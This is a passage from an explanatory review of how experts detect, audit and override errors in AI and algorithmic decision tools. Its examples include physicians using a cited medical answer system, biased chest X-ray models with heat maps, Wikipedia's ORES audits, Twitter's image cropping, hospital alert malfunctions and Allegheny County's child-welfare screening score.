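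Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice. Every physician saw citations, so the study can't show what the citations added to the answer alone.

The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. In 44 decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong, and the physician did not go on to find the right answer in any of them.

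To see how the physicians used the advice, Chanda's team took two measures from earlier work. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers decisions in which the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers those in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong:

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{switched to CORA's right answer}}{\text{physician wrong, CORA right}},\qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{\text{kept own right answer}}{\text{physician right, CORA wrong}}.$$

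Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100%. Someone who always followed CORA would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%. The measures leave out decisions in which the person and CORA were both wrong, so they don't count a shared error as automation bias.

| Physician's view of the citations | RAIR: adopted correct advice | RSR: resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
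| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

Physicians were much more likely to adopt CORA's answer, right or wrong, when a citation seemed to support it. In 15 of 23 cases, they gave up a right answer for a wrong one that a citation seemed to support.

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Even in a sample that small, chance would rarely produce a gap as wide as the one between 92% and 35%, but the true size of the gap is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 35% figure runs from 17% to 53%.

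The cause of the gap is also unclear, because the researchers did not randomise which citations seemed supportive. The physicians judged that after they had seen CORA's answer. A physician who had already begun to doubt their own answer may have read the passage more generously, in which case the doubt would explain both the rating and the switch. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it, and with no passages at all.

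The physicians were sensible to trust a supportive citation, although this also led them to accept wrong answers that came with a convincing passage. In decisions where only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was right 84% of the time when a citation seemed supportive (121 of 144) and 67% of the time when none did (50 of 75). The physicians could have relied on CORA more. Even when no citation seemed supportive, they were right in 53% of these decisions, less often than if they had always switched to CORA's answer.

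Professionals can also resist advice without judging it well. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 82 of 569 cases (14%, an RSR of 85.6%) and gave up a wrong answer for right advice in 139 of 1,384 (a RAIR of 10%). They rarely changed their answers, and right advice was no more likely than wrong advice to change them.

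### Heat maps and a biased model

Before language models became common in medicine, the debate about AI explanations was mostly about heat maps. US regulators had asked for AI software whose logic clinicians could review, hoping that clinicians would notice when it was faulty. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested that hope on 457 hospital clinicians. Each saw short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary model and some with predictions from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

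| | Change from 73.0% baseline accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model, heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the lost points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps revealed this flaw by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. To use this information, a clinician had to notice that the highlighting was in the wrong place, understand that this made the prediction worthless, and diagnose the patient without it.

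The trial shows that heat maps failed to protect clinicians, but it doesn't show that they did harm, because accuracy fell by slightly more without them. Some later writing makes the result sound worse than it was. For example, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy with explanations as evidence that explanations can be counterproductive.

Explanations worked much better in an older experiment. Ribeiro's team built a classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture, and showed its predictions on ten photographs to 27 graduate students. Ten of them trusted the classifier at first. After they saw which parts of each picture it had used, only three did, and the number who named snow as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25. But the students had all taken a machine-learning course and were judging the model as a whole, and snow is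 easier to recognise as a mistaken cue than bone density is. Heat maps may therefore be more useful to someone investigating a model than to a clinician deciding about one patient.

Experiments on related questions since 2023 have had mixed results. The 2026 systematic review of medical imaging describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions. Accuracy was 88.5% with heat maps added, but that further increase was not statistically significant. In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, a study of glaucoma referrals in primary care, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that explanations produced after the prediction made participants rely more on wrong advice.

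The best evidence for explanations comes from those built for a particular specialty. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists reached 79.9% balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) with a model's predictions alone, and 82.7% when it also gave explanations in dermatologists' own terms. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. The higher average could still mean only that they agreed more often with a good model. A more relevant study, cited in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), deliberately mixed right and wrong recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations did better on a measure that counted both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

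Expertise probably explains part of the disagreement. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Explanations written by a language model increased automation bias among the lay people, while experienced physicians were resilient. The lead author said that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner" (quoted in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

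### Does the explanation make the answer easier to check?

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a theory of why some explanations help and most don't. It focuses on *complementary performance*, where a person and a system together do better than either would alone.

1. A person who can't tell whether a particular piece of advice is right has to follow the advice every time or ignore it every time.
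2. Following it every time gives the system's accuracy, and ignoring it gives the person's own. Neither beats the better of the two.
3. To do better, the person has to identify which individual answers are right.
4. Without help, that means solving the problem from scratch, so the advice saves no work.
5. An explanation therefore improves decisions only to the extent that it makes the answer cheaper to verify.

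Fok and Weld use the example of a maze. If a system reports only that there is a way through, a person would have to search the whole maze to check. If the system also draws the route, the person can follow it in seconds. A checkable answer is useful even from a poor system. Fok and Weld imagine a system that is right 10% of the time and a person who is right 50% of the time but can always tell whether the system is right. Together they are right 55% of the time ($0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5$).

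Researchers sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation let people verify the system's answer. In all five tests where it did, the person and system together outperformed either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the system's answers and confidence scores.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations "enable verification" after the results were known. They count written reasons as verifiable in one set of tests with questions about long texts and as unverifiable in another. The first set let people question the system, which may justify the difference. The fourth premise is also too strong for many experts in this field. A doctor who remembers the visit can verify much of a drafted note without an explanation. The argument fits best where the person and the system have the same evidence,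 as with a scan or an exam question.

Citations come closest to letting a reader verify an answer directly. If a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and shows a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can stop there. CORA's citations were often less conclusive. In decisions where only the physician or only CORA was right, physicians found a supportive passage for 121 of CORA's 171 right answers, but also for 23 of its 48 wrong ones. The citations made checking easier, but a check had only about a one-in-two chance of revealing an error. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer, and a reader may not notice.

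A heat map is less useful for checking most answers. Fok and Weld use the example of a film review that praises the special effects but concludes that the film was terrible. A system that labels the review "positive" and highlights the praise gives a believable reason for a wrong answer, and the reader has to read the whole review to discover the mistake. A system can also highlight something irrelevant and still give the right answer. A heat map can still make it easy to confirm that something is present. If the software marks a suspected nodule, the radiologist can look at that spot. A radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) described doing this. But when the software marks nothing, the radiologist has to search the whole image to confirm that nothing is there.

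How easily an expert can check a written rationale depends on the reasons it gives. An expert can check "The potassium was 6.1 this morning" against the record in seconds, but can't check "On balance the picture favours heart failure" without redoing the diagnosis. Even a rationale made entirely of true facts may leave out the one that points the other way. Rationales also persuade people whether or not they are sound. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which written explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

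Lack's team would go further and discourage models from giving users reasons at all, partly because the reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue, however, that it matters little whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it accurately describes the model's reasoning, as long as it lets the reader verify the answer. Their argument is persuasive for a single decision, since a doctor who confirms the potassium result has learned something about the patient however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters much more to someone trying to find out why the system keeps making the same mistake.

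### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to change when the expert sees the advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes designs that help people understand a system's reliability from designs that get them to consider the evidence themselves. The second group includes *cognitive forcing*, interface features that make people think before they accept an answer, for example by requiring them to record their own answer first. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a 2021 experiment in which people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface included such features.

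Newer results are less encouraging. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) compared showing advice immediately with several designs that made people engage with the task first. None of these designs significantly improved overall performance. When people could choose whether to see the advice, they were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they asked for it when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the system's errors but also missed some of its right answers. Bokov's team also cites a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than physicians using conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI were not shown to do better than the AI alone.

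Every physician in the CORA study also committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, yet they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. A disagreement between the two answers shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. To find out, the expert needs more evidence or a colleague, and both take time. Fok and Weld note that cognitive forcing in general makes work slower, more effortful and less satisfying.

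### Showing uncertainty

Explanations and citations change how much work it takes to check an answer. A confidence score can help the expert decide which answers to check. Radiologists in the interview study asked for such scores. One explained, "I trust it more when it shows confidence levels," which is slightly worrying because a score should make people trust some answers more and others less.

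Scores can also make people too cautious. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which pharmacists checked whether mock prescriptions had been filled with the right medicine. Those who saw only the system's advice tended to rely on it too much, especially when it missed an error. Those who also saw its uncertainty were more likely than either that group or pharmacists working alone to reject correctly filled medicines that the system had advised them to accept. The extra caution may be worthwhile, because an unnecessary rejection usually wastes a few minutes and a missed error can injure someone, but it isn't clear that the pharmacists became better at distinguishing correctly filled prescriptions from incorrect ones.

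A confidence score that discriminates well can save a lot of work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the system marks 100 as uncertain, including 35 of the wrong ones. An expert who checks only those 100 looks at about three outputs for each error, compared with 20 if they checked everything. The other 15 errors are among the 900 outputs that the system presented as reliable. The expert would have to check 60 of those to find each error, and the display gives them a reason not to try. The score cannot identify these confident errors, so somebody has to check a sample of the answers that nobody doubted to find out how common they are.

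## Working out from outside what has gone wrong

A Wikipedia editor who sees a red dot beside a newcomer's good edit has detected an error. To diagnose it, the editor must work out whether the model keeps making this mistake, which people or cases it affects if so, and what causes it. Experts who can see only a model's outputs can often establish that a pattern exists and whom it affects, provided they collect enough cases. They can rarely establish the cause, because different faults can produce the same output.

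Many people never collect cases of a model's errors. Levonian, Hagen and colleagues (2024) write in *ORES-Inspect* that, in their experience as Wikipedia editors, most feedback on machine-learning systems is based on a single bad prediction that someone noticed while doing other editing. One bad prediction is weak evidence of a fault. If 85% of a model's flags are right when it is working as intended, 15 in every 100 are still wrong, and a complaint about one of them can't show whether the model has developed a fault.

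### How ORES-Inspect turns a complaint into a sample

ORES-Inspect is a web tool that Levonian and colleagues built so that editors could audit the model behind Wikipedia's coloured dots. An audit has four steps:

1. The editor chooses which edits to look at, such as those by newcomers or those on pages about LGBT history.
2. The editor picks one of two lists of edits on which the model and the community disagreed. "Unexpected Consensus" contains edits that the model predicted to be damaging but nobody reverted within a year, so many are probably false positives. "Unexpected Reverts" contains edits that the model predicted to be harmless but somebody reverted, so many are probably false negatives.
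3. The editor reads individual edits and labels each one as damaging or not.
4. The editor reviews the totals, compares groups if that is the question, and takes the results to the developers.

The two lists save a lot of labelling, because an editor who drew edits at random would have to read many correct predictions to find each wrong one. But the lists omit errors that the model and the community both make. If the model flags a good edit and a patroller who sees the red dot reverts it, the model and the community agree, so the edit appears on neither list. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that flags make reverts more likely, so this probably happens regularly, and these are the false positives that hurt newcomers most. The lists also omit vandalism that both the model and the editors missed. To find either kind of error, an auditor has to label some edits drawn at random.

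The tool covers 35.6 million edits that people made to English Wikipedia in 2019, the last year for which the model's original predictions were available. It was a prototype for studying how editors think about auditing, and the 2024 paper presents the tool's design rather than the results of audits.

### What two samples of 100 can show

Suppose an editor suspects that the model is harder on newcomers. The editor draws 100 flagged edits by newcomers and 100 by experienced contributors at random, and judges each without looking at who made it. In this invented example, 30 of the newcomers' edits turn out to be good edits wrongly flagged, against 12 of the experienced contributors'. The difference is 18 percentage points, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is

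$$0.30-0.12\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{100}+\frac{0.12\times0.88}{100}}\;=\;0.18\pm0.11,$$

or roughly 7 to 29 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, so the editor has good evidence of a pattern, although its size remains uncertain.

A single complaint could not have shown this. One wrongly flagged newcomer would be unsurprising whether the true rate were 30% or 12%, and the complaint would not show how many flags were right or how experienced contributors fare. Even a handful of cases is not enough. If the editor had labelled ten edits from each group and found three wrong flags among newcomers and one among experienced contributors, the gap would be 20 points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −14 to 54.

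The labelling rule can matter more than the sample size. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations. The share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard applied. Similarly, a Wikipedia editor who forgives clumsy but well-meant edits will count more false positives than a stricter colleague would. A comparison between groups of contributors can still be valid if the editor applies the same rule to both, and hiding the contributors' names makes that easier.

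Because every edit in the example had been flagged, the two samples contain no false negatives. To estimate those, the editor has to look at edits that the model did not flag. Suppose newcomers made 10,000 edits and the model flagged 1,000, of which 700 were damaging. The editor labels 100 of the other 9,000 and finds three damaging ones. That rate suggests 270 missed edits among the 9,000, so the model missed about 28% of the damage (270 of 970). But with a count as small as three, the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5% of the unflagged edits, so the model may have missed anywhere from 7% to 52% of the damage. Estimating false negatives well therefore takes far more labelling than estimating false positives. The list of unexpected reverts makes missed damage quicker to find, but it leaves out any damage that nobody reverted.

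### Comparing cases and changing inputs

The invented audit shows a gap without explaining it. The model might treat a new account as a warning sign, or newcomers might make more harmless edits that resemble vandalism. One way to narrow down the cause is to compare cases that differ in only one respect, such as similar edits to similar pages by new and old accounts.

Doctors can do the same with an AI scribe, even though they can't rerun a visit. The scribe that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's may have mixed up the speakers, or it may have identified the speaker correctly but not the person being discussed. A clinic could compare notes from visits where a companion spoke against notes from visits where the patient came alone and described a relative's illness. If both sets of notes record relatives' illnesses as the patient's own, mixing up speakers can't be the whole explanation.

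*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scribe vendor, Canvas Medical, investigated a fault like this. One clinician had reported that a note was nearly perfect but attributed psychiatric problems to the patient when she had been describing her father's. The company traced such errors to the *prompt*, the written instructions that the software gives its language model, which was vague about speakers. No clinician could have seen that from the notes. The company rewrote the prompt and also switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart, and complaints of this kind fell sharply. Because it made both changes, the fall doesn't show how much of the problem came from the prompt and how much from the speech recognition.

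Users can test a tool much more precisely when they can choose its input. Hotel guests on Booking.com discovered that giving the lowest mark for every aspect of a stay produced an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. They tried other combinations and confirmed that the score would not go lower. A few trials were enough to establish this because the site applied a fixed formula to everyone. The guests couldn't tell from these trials whether the company had meant to flatter poor hotels or had merely designed a bad formula.

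A tendency is harder to pin down than a fixed rule, as Twitter users found in 2020. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how a white user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and Twitter's automatic cropping showed only the user. He swapped their positions and got the same result. Another user put Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that the software was selecting McConnell's red tie over Obama's blue one, so users swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Each test changed one thing and ruled out one explanation, but only for that pair of photographs.

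Twitter's researchers then studied the model with full access to it. In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), they randomly paired photographs of celebrities 10,000 times for each comparison between groups. The model favoured women over men and, to a smaller extent, white people over Black people. When a white woman was paired with a Black man, it chose the woman 63.5% of the time. Anyone testing a single such pair therefore had more than a one-in-three chance of seeing the opposite result. Repeating the test with that pair would not have helped, because the software always crops a given picture the same way.

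One Twitter user had already run a more careful experiment, with 92 trials using a standard set of faces, and the results suggested a preference for Black faces instead. Yee and colleagues suspect that the backgrounds explain the difference. The user's pictures had white backgrounds, against which darker skin stands out, while most of the celebrity photographs had dark ones. Changing one input in a test shows its effect only under the conditions the tester happened to hold fixed.

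With access to the model, the researchers could score each face separately instead of side by side. This reversed the preference for white men over Black men, so the rest of the picture was clearly affecting the scores. Users who saw only the crops could not see these scores. The researchers also investigated complaints that the software cropped to women's bodies. In 100 photographs of each sex, no more than three crops missed the head, and those landed on things like the numbers on sports shirts, for men and women alike. Even with access to the model, the researchers call their explanation of the racial gap, that the model favours high contrast, speculative.

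Outside experiments also assume that the tester sees what other users see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists as an advantage of querying a system directly that the results reflect how it behaves in practice. But *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out that simulated tests, which start afresh each time, can miss harms that arise as a personalised tool interacts with a particular user. A clinician whose AI scribe has adapted to their style might see errors that never appear in a colleague's test account.

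### Pooling what different people see

The Twitter users made progress because thousands of them shared and criticised one another's tests. Shen and colleagues, who collected 15 cases, call this *everyday algorithm auditing*, in which people detect, examine and try to understand a system's harmful behaviour through their ordinary use of it. Ordinary users can notice problems that developers don't think to test for. One product team spent months looking for racial and gender bias in its image-captioning software, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

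But a large group can share a suspicion without having the right comparison to test it. From about 2011, small-business owners complained that Yelp, the review site, hid their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. Others on the site's forums suggested that Yelp's review filter was hiding reviews from accounts that looked fake, such as those with no photograph and few friends. Deciding between these explanations required comparing businesses that refused advertising with similar ones that bought it or never received a sales call, but the owners on the forums were mostly those whose reviews had disappeared. The complaints attracted wide publicity and led to lawsuits, which failed for lack of scientific evidence. Shen's team found its 15 cases largely through news and social media, so the collection can't show how often users' suspicions are right.

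*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes IndieLabel, a tool that lets people without technical training test a suspicion across a whole system, in this case a model that scores how toxic online comments are. A participant rates a small number of comments, and the tool uses ratings by many people in the model's training data to predict how that participant would rate thousands more. It then shows the topics on which the participant and the model would differ most, and helps the participant write a report. Seventeen participants found problems that experts had already identified, along with some that had received little attention, such as veiled hate that the model missed and reclaimed slurs that it flagged too often.

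This works partly because the tool has access to more than the model's outputs. It needs the individual ratings in the training data, which a hospital that buys a product is unlikely to get. Also, when one person disagrees with the model, the model is not necessarily wrong, particularly on a matter like toxicity.

Later projects have extended the idea to systems that generate text and images, and to particular communities. *WeAudit* (2025) studied the users who carry out audits and the industry practitioners who receive the results. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) designed auditing tools with educators in Hawai`i, and notes that developers who want user audits now tend to recruit from crowdworking platforms, which may not be the most productive source. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collects real conversations with language models, along with what each user was trying to do and whether they thought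 it had worked. The users' judgments help with diagnosis because a transcript alone often doesn't show that an answer was useless.

Professionals who pool their observations can also find out whom a problem affects. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from vaccine safety. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, among vaccinated patients in general. Researchers had to analyse many reports together before they saw that the raised risk appeared to be limited to younger men.

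However, reports are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because they come from whoever chooses to write. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed feedback from 50,123 visits at a large US hospital system. Of 470 physicians, 55 left written comments, and one of them wrote 151 of the 467 comments. Sleep medicine accounted for 17% of the safety-related comments, apparently because a single sleep specialist wrote so many. The scribe may be no worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. To find out, the hospital would have to do what the Wikipedia editor in the example did and label random samples of notes from sleep medicine and other departments.

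### One symptom, several causes

Hospital alerts show how hard it can be to work out a fault's cause from its symptoms. Most of these alerts are simple handwritten rules, such as "if the patient has taken this drug for a year without a thyroid test, suggest one", so their faults ought to be easier to find than those in a trained model. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated the number of missing or unwarranted alerts by comparing each faulty period with normal ones.

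| Alert | What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | About 9,800 alerts missing over three years | The drug's internal code had changed, and the rule still used the old one |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | About 177,000 missing over 850 days | Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking, apparently by accident, which disabled the rule |
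| Reminders of all kinds | About 859,000 unwarranted alerts within days | A software upgrade |
| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart patients | About 70,000 unwarranted alerts in 19 days | An outside drug-classification service had failed after a server restart |

From a clinician's chair, the changed code and the disabled rule looked identical, since in both cases an alert failed to appear. The upgrade and the failed outside service both produced alerts that made no sense for the patient. (After the upgrade, one healthy two-month-old boy's record suggested a mammogram.)

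Users reported both floods of unwarranted alerts almost at once, though it took several weeks to trace the failed drug service. Nobody reported the missing alerts. Clinicians see dozens of alerts and have little reason to think about one that didn't appear. One of the researchers discovered the thyroid fault by chance while demonstrating the system, and the team found the lead-test fault only when it then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts. Of 29 chief medical information officers (the doctors responsible for a hospital's computer systems) whom the team also surveyed, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users' reports and six from reviewing performance data. The faults that hospitals know about are therefore probably skewed towards those that produce unwarranted alerts.

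Comparing cases could have narrowed down both silent faults. The thyroid alert kept working for patients who had started amiodarone before November 2009, because their records still had the old code. A doctor who compared patients with and without the alert might have noticed that the two groups were divided by when they had started the drug, which would suggest that something had changed that month. Reminders about lead tests also kept appearing for children aged one, three and four, which would point to a fault in the rule for two-year-olds rather than in the test results that all four rules used. But neither comparison would have revealed the cause, which was a changed code in the first case and a stray condition about smoking in the second.

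Complaints that an alert "shouldn't have fired" are just as ambiguous, because similar complaints can need different fixes. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes several from two US health systems. In one case, staff had accidentally released a test version of a drug-interaction alert that fired for every adult, and it needed to be withdrawn. In another, a user overrode an alert with the comment that the patient had already received a beta blocker, and the team discovered that its list of beta blockers omitted carvedilol. Adding it cut the number of alerts by 97%. Clinicians complained that a third alert, which warned of sepsis, was firing for patients who were not septic, but the team decided that the main problem was that the alert didn't explain why it had appeared. It added the reasons and left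 the rule as it was.

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, classified 68 malfunctions from 14 sites and found the same patterns recurring across sites. The most common causes were mistakes in building a rule, mistakes in conceiving it and the arrival of new terms.

### Which causes need someone inside

An expert can usually narrow the list of likely causes by establishing when an error began and which cases it affects. To confirm one of them, the expert needs records that the deployer or the vendor holds.

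| Suspected cause | What an expert might see | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed code or term | Errors only in cases that began after a certain date | Deployer, from its record of code changes |
| Edited or disabled rule | One alert stops while similar ones continue | Deployer, from the rule's history |
| Failing outside service | Everything that relies on the same information goes wrong together | Deployer, from connection logs, then whoever runs the service |
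| Software upgrade | Many unrelated outputs go wrong at once | Deployer for the date, vendor for the code |
| Vague prompt or new language model | A recurring type of mistake, or a sudden change in the mix of errors | Vendor |
| Training data | A lasting gap between groups | Vendor, and possibly nobody |

The deployer's own records may be incomplete. At Brigham and Women's, staff were supposed to log every change to a rule by hand, but the log showed no change to the lead-test rule since 2006. A fault in a separate, automatic log made it impossible to reconstruct the sequence of edits. The investigators had the hospital restore old backup tapes and compared earlier and later versions of the rule. They could do this because the hospital had written the software itself. Most hospitals buy theirs, and Wright and colleagues expect that a similar investigation at those hospitals would need the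 vendor's help, since the hospital may have neither the source code nor access to the developers.

With systems that write text, the vendor holds even more of the evidence. Shah and colleagues compared seven versions of their scribe on 823 cases, scoring each draft against criteria that clinicians or a language model had written for that case. Three rounds of changes to the prompts and the software's structure left the median score at about 84%. The next version used newer language models, and the score rose to about 95%. A model update can presumably also introduce errors, and a doctor would see only that the notes had changed. The doctor could still tell the vendor which week the change happened and supply a few drafts from before and after, which is enough for an engineer to look up what the company released that week.

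## Overriding a single decision

An expert who thinks an output is wrong still has to decide the case. Most of the systems described so far let the expert override the output. For example, a doctor can strike out a sentence, and an editor can leave a flagged edit alone. But working conditions can make overriding difficult or risky. A worker may have ten minutes for each case and a form that already shows the system's answer. A supervisor may have to approve every departure from that answer, or a manager may count departures against a target. The worker may also expect to be blamed for a bad outcome after overriding the system, but not after following its recommendation.

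A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a worker puts the chance that the system is wrong at $q$, and a wrong decision does harm $L$ whether the worker or the system makes it. Overriding then helps the person affected, on average, whenever $q$ is above one half. If overriding also costs the worker $k$ in time, paperwork or trouble, and the worker weighs that cost against the harm, the worker overrides only when

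$$q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2L}.$$

When the burden of overriding, $k$, is zero, the worker overrides whenever the system is more likely wrong than right. If $k$ is 40% of $L$, the worker has to be 70% sure that the system is wrong. Once $k$ reaches $L$, the worker never overrides, even when certain. Hotline workers don't do this calculation, but it explains how two offices with identical rules could override at very different rates, and why a low override rate is poor evidence that a system is right.

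### The Allegheny screening tool

The most closely studied overrides come from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible neglect, a call screener takes down the details, looks up the family's records and recommends whether the county should investigate. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since August 2016, which turns hundreds of items of county data into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest). A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the final decision.

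The tool's first version used two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years of an investigation, and the other whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Staff saw the highest score either model gave any child in the family.

In Allegheny County, a foster-care score of 18 or more produced the label "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate, but a supervisor could overrule it by documenting a reason. The county later added a default for low scores. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's Department of Human Services, describes the newer rules. A score of 18 to 20 sets the decision to "investigate" if any child in the household is under 16. A score of 1 to 12 sets it to "do not investigate" if every child is at least seven.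 Supervisors can change either default, and the county says they do so regularly.

Researchers' estimates of how often supervisors overruled the original label range from 21% to 37%. Even 21% is high for a decision labelled "mandatory". The estimates differ partly because some researchers counted children and others counted referrals (hotline reports, which may each concern several children).

### The glitch

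For at least the first year and a half, some of the scores were wrong. The tool's live database queries returned zeros for items that were not zero, so the model could score a family with a long history as if it had a short one. Most scores were close to correct, but some were far off, and more were too low than too high. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could open the same databases and see the correct records.

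*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this as a natural experiment, one that nobody could ethically have set up. For 11,802 referrals where a score had appeared and staff could choose whether to investigate, it compares the score staff saw with the score the model gave when it had the correct inputs. (Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, whatever the score.) If staff had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct.

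| What staff saw | Whether it was right | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label | All cases with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Label appeared by mistake | 57% |

Staff were about twice as likely to choose a family for investigation if its displayed score was too low than if the same score was correct or too high. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, the share chosen hardly varied with the displayed score, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations suggest that staff chose well. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, against 15% of the rest. The county says investigators never see the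 score, so it is unlikely to have influenced them.

The screeners may not have noticed any of the tool's errors. They read the records and formed a view before running the tool, so they would have produced much the same pattern if they had ignored the score completely. Staff do seem to have responded to the tool's arrival, since the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But they investigated those cases about as often when the displayed score was low, so the score can't explain the whole rise. The tool may have made people read the records more carefully, or something else in the office may have changed.

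The comparison also treats the model's corrected score as the right answer. It shows that people with access to the underlying records can make up for missing data, but it doesn't test the harder question of whether they can tell when the model has the correct data and is still wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result partly to the office's working conditions. Staff heard the call and could consult the original records, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, an advantage the office loses as those people leave.

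### Senior and junior staff

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, looked at whether newer staff depended more on the score. They divided 76 screeners into 11 seniors, who had worked at the hotline before the tool arrived, 16 juniors, who had only ever worked with it, and 49 temporary staff. For otherwise similar referrals, each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points for seniors and 1.1 for juniors. From the lowest score to the highest, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors.

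Junior staff followed the score somewhat more closely than their senior colleagues, but Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear difference in how well the two groups compensated for the glitch. This is mildly reassuring about loss of skill, although there were only 16 junior staff, and they worked beside seniors whom they could ask.

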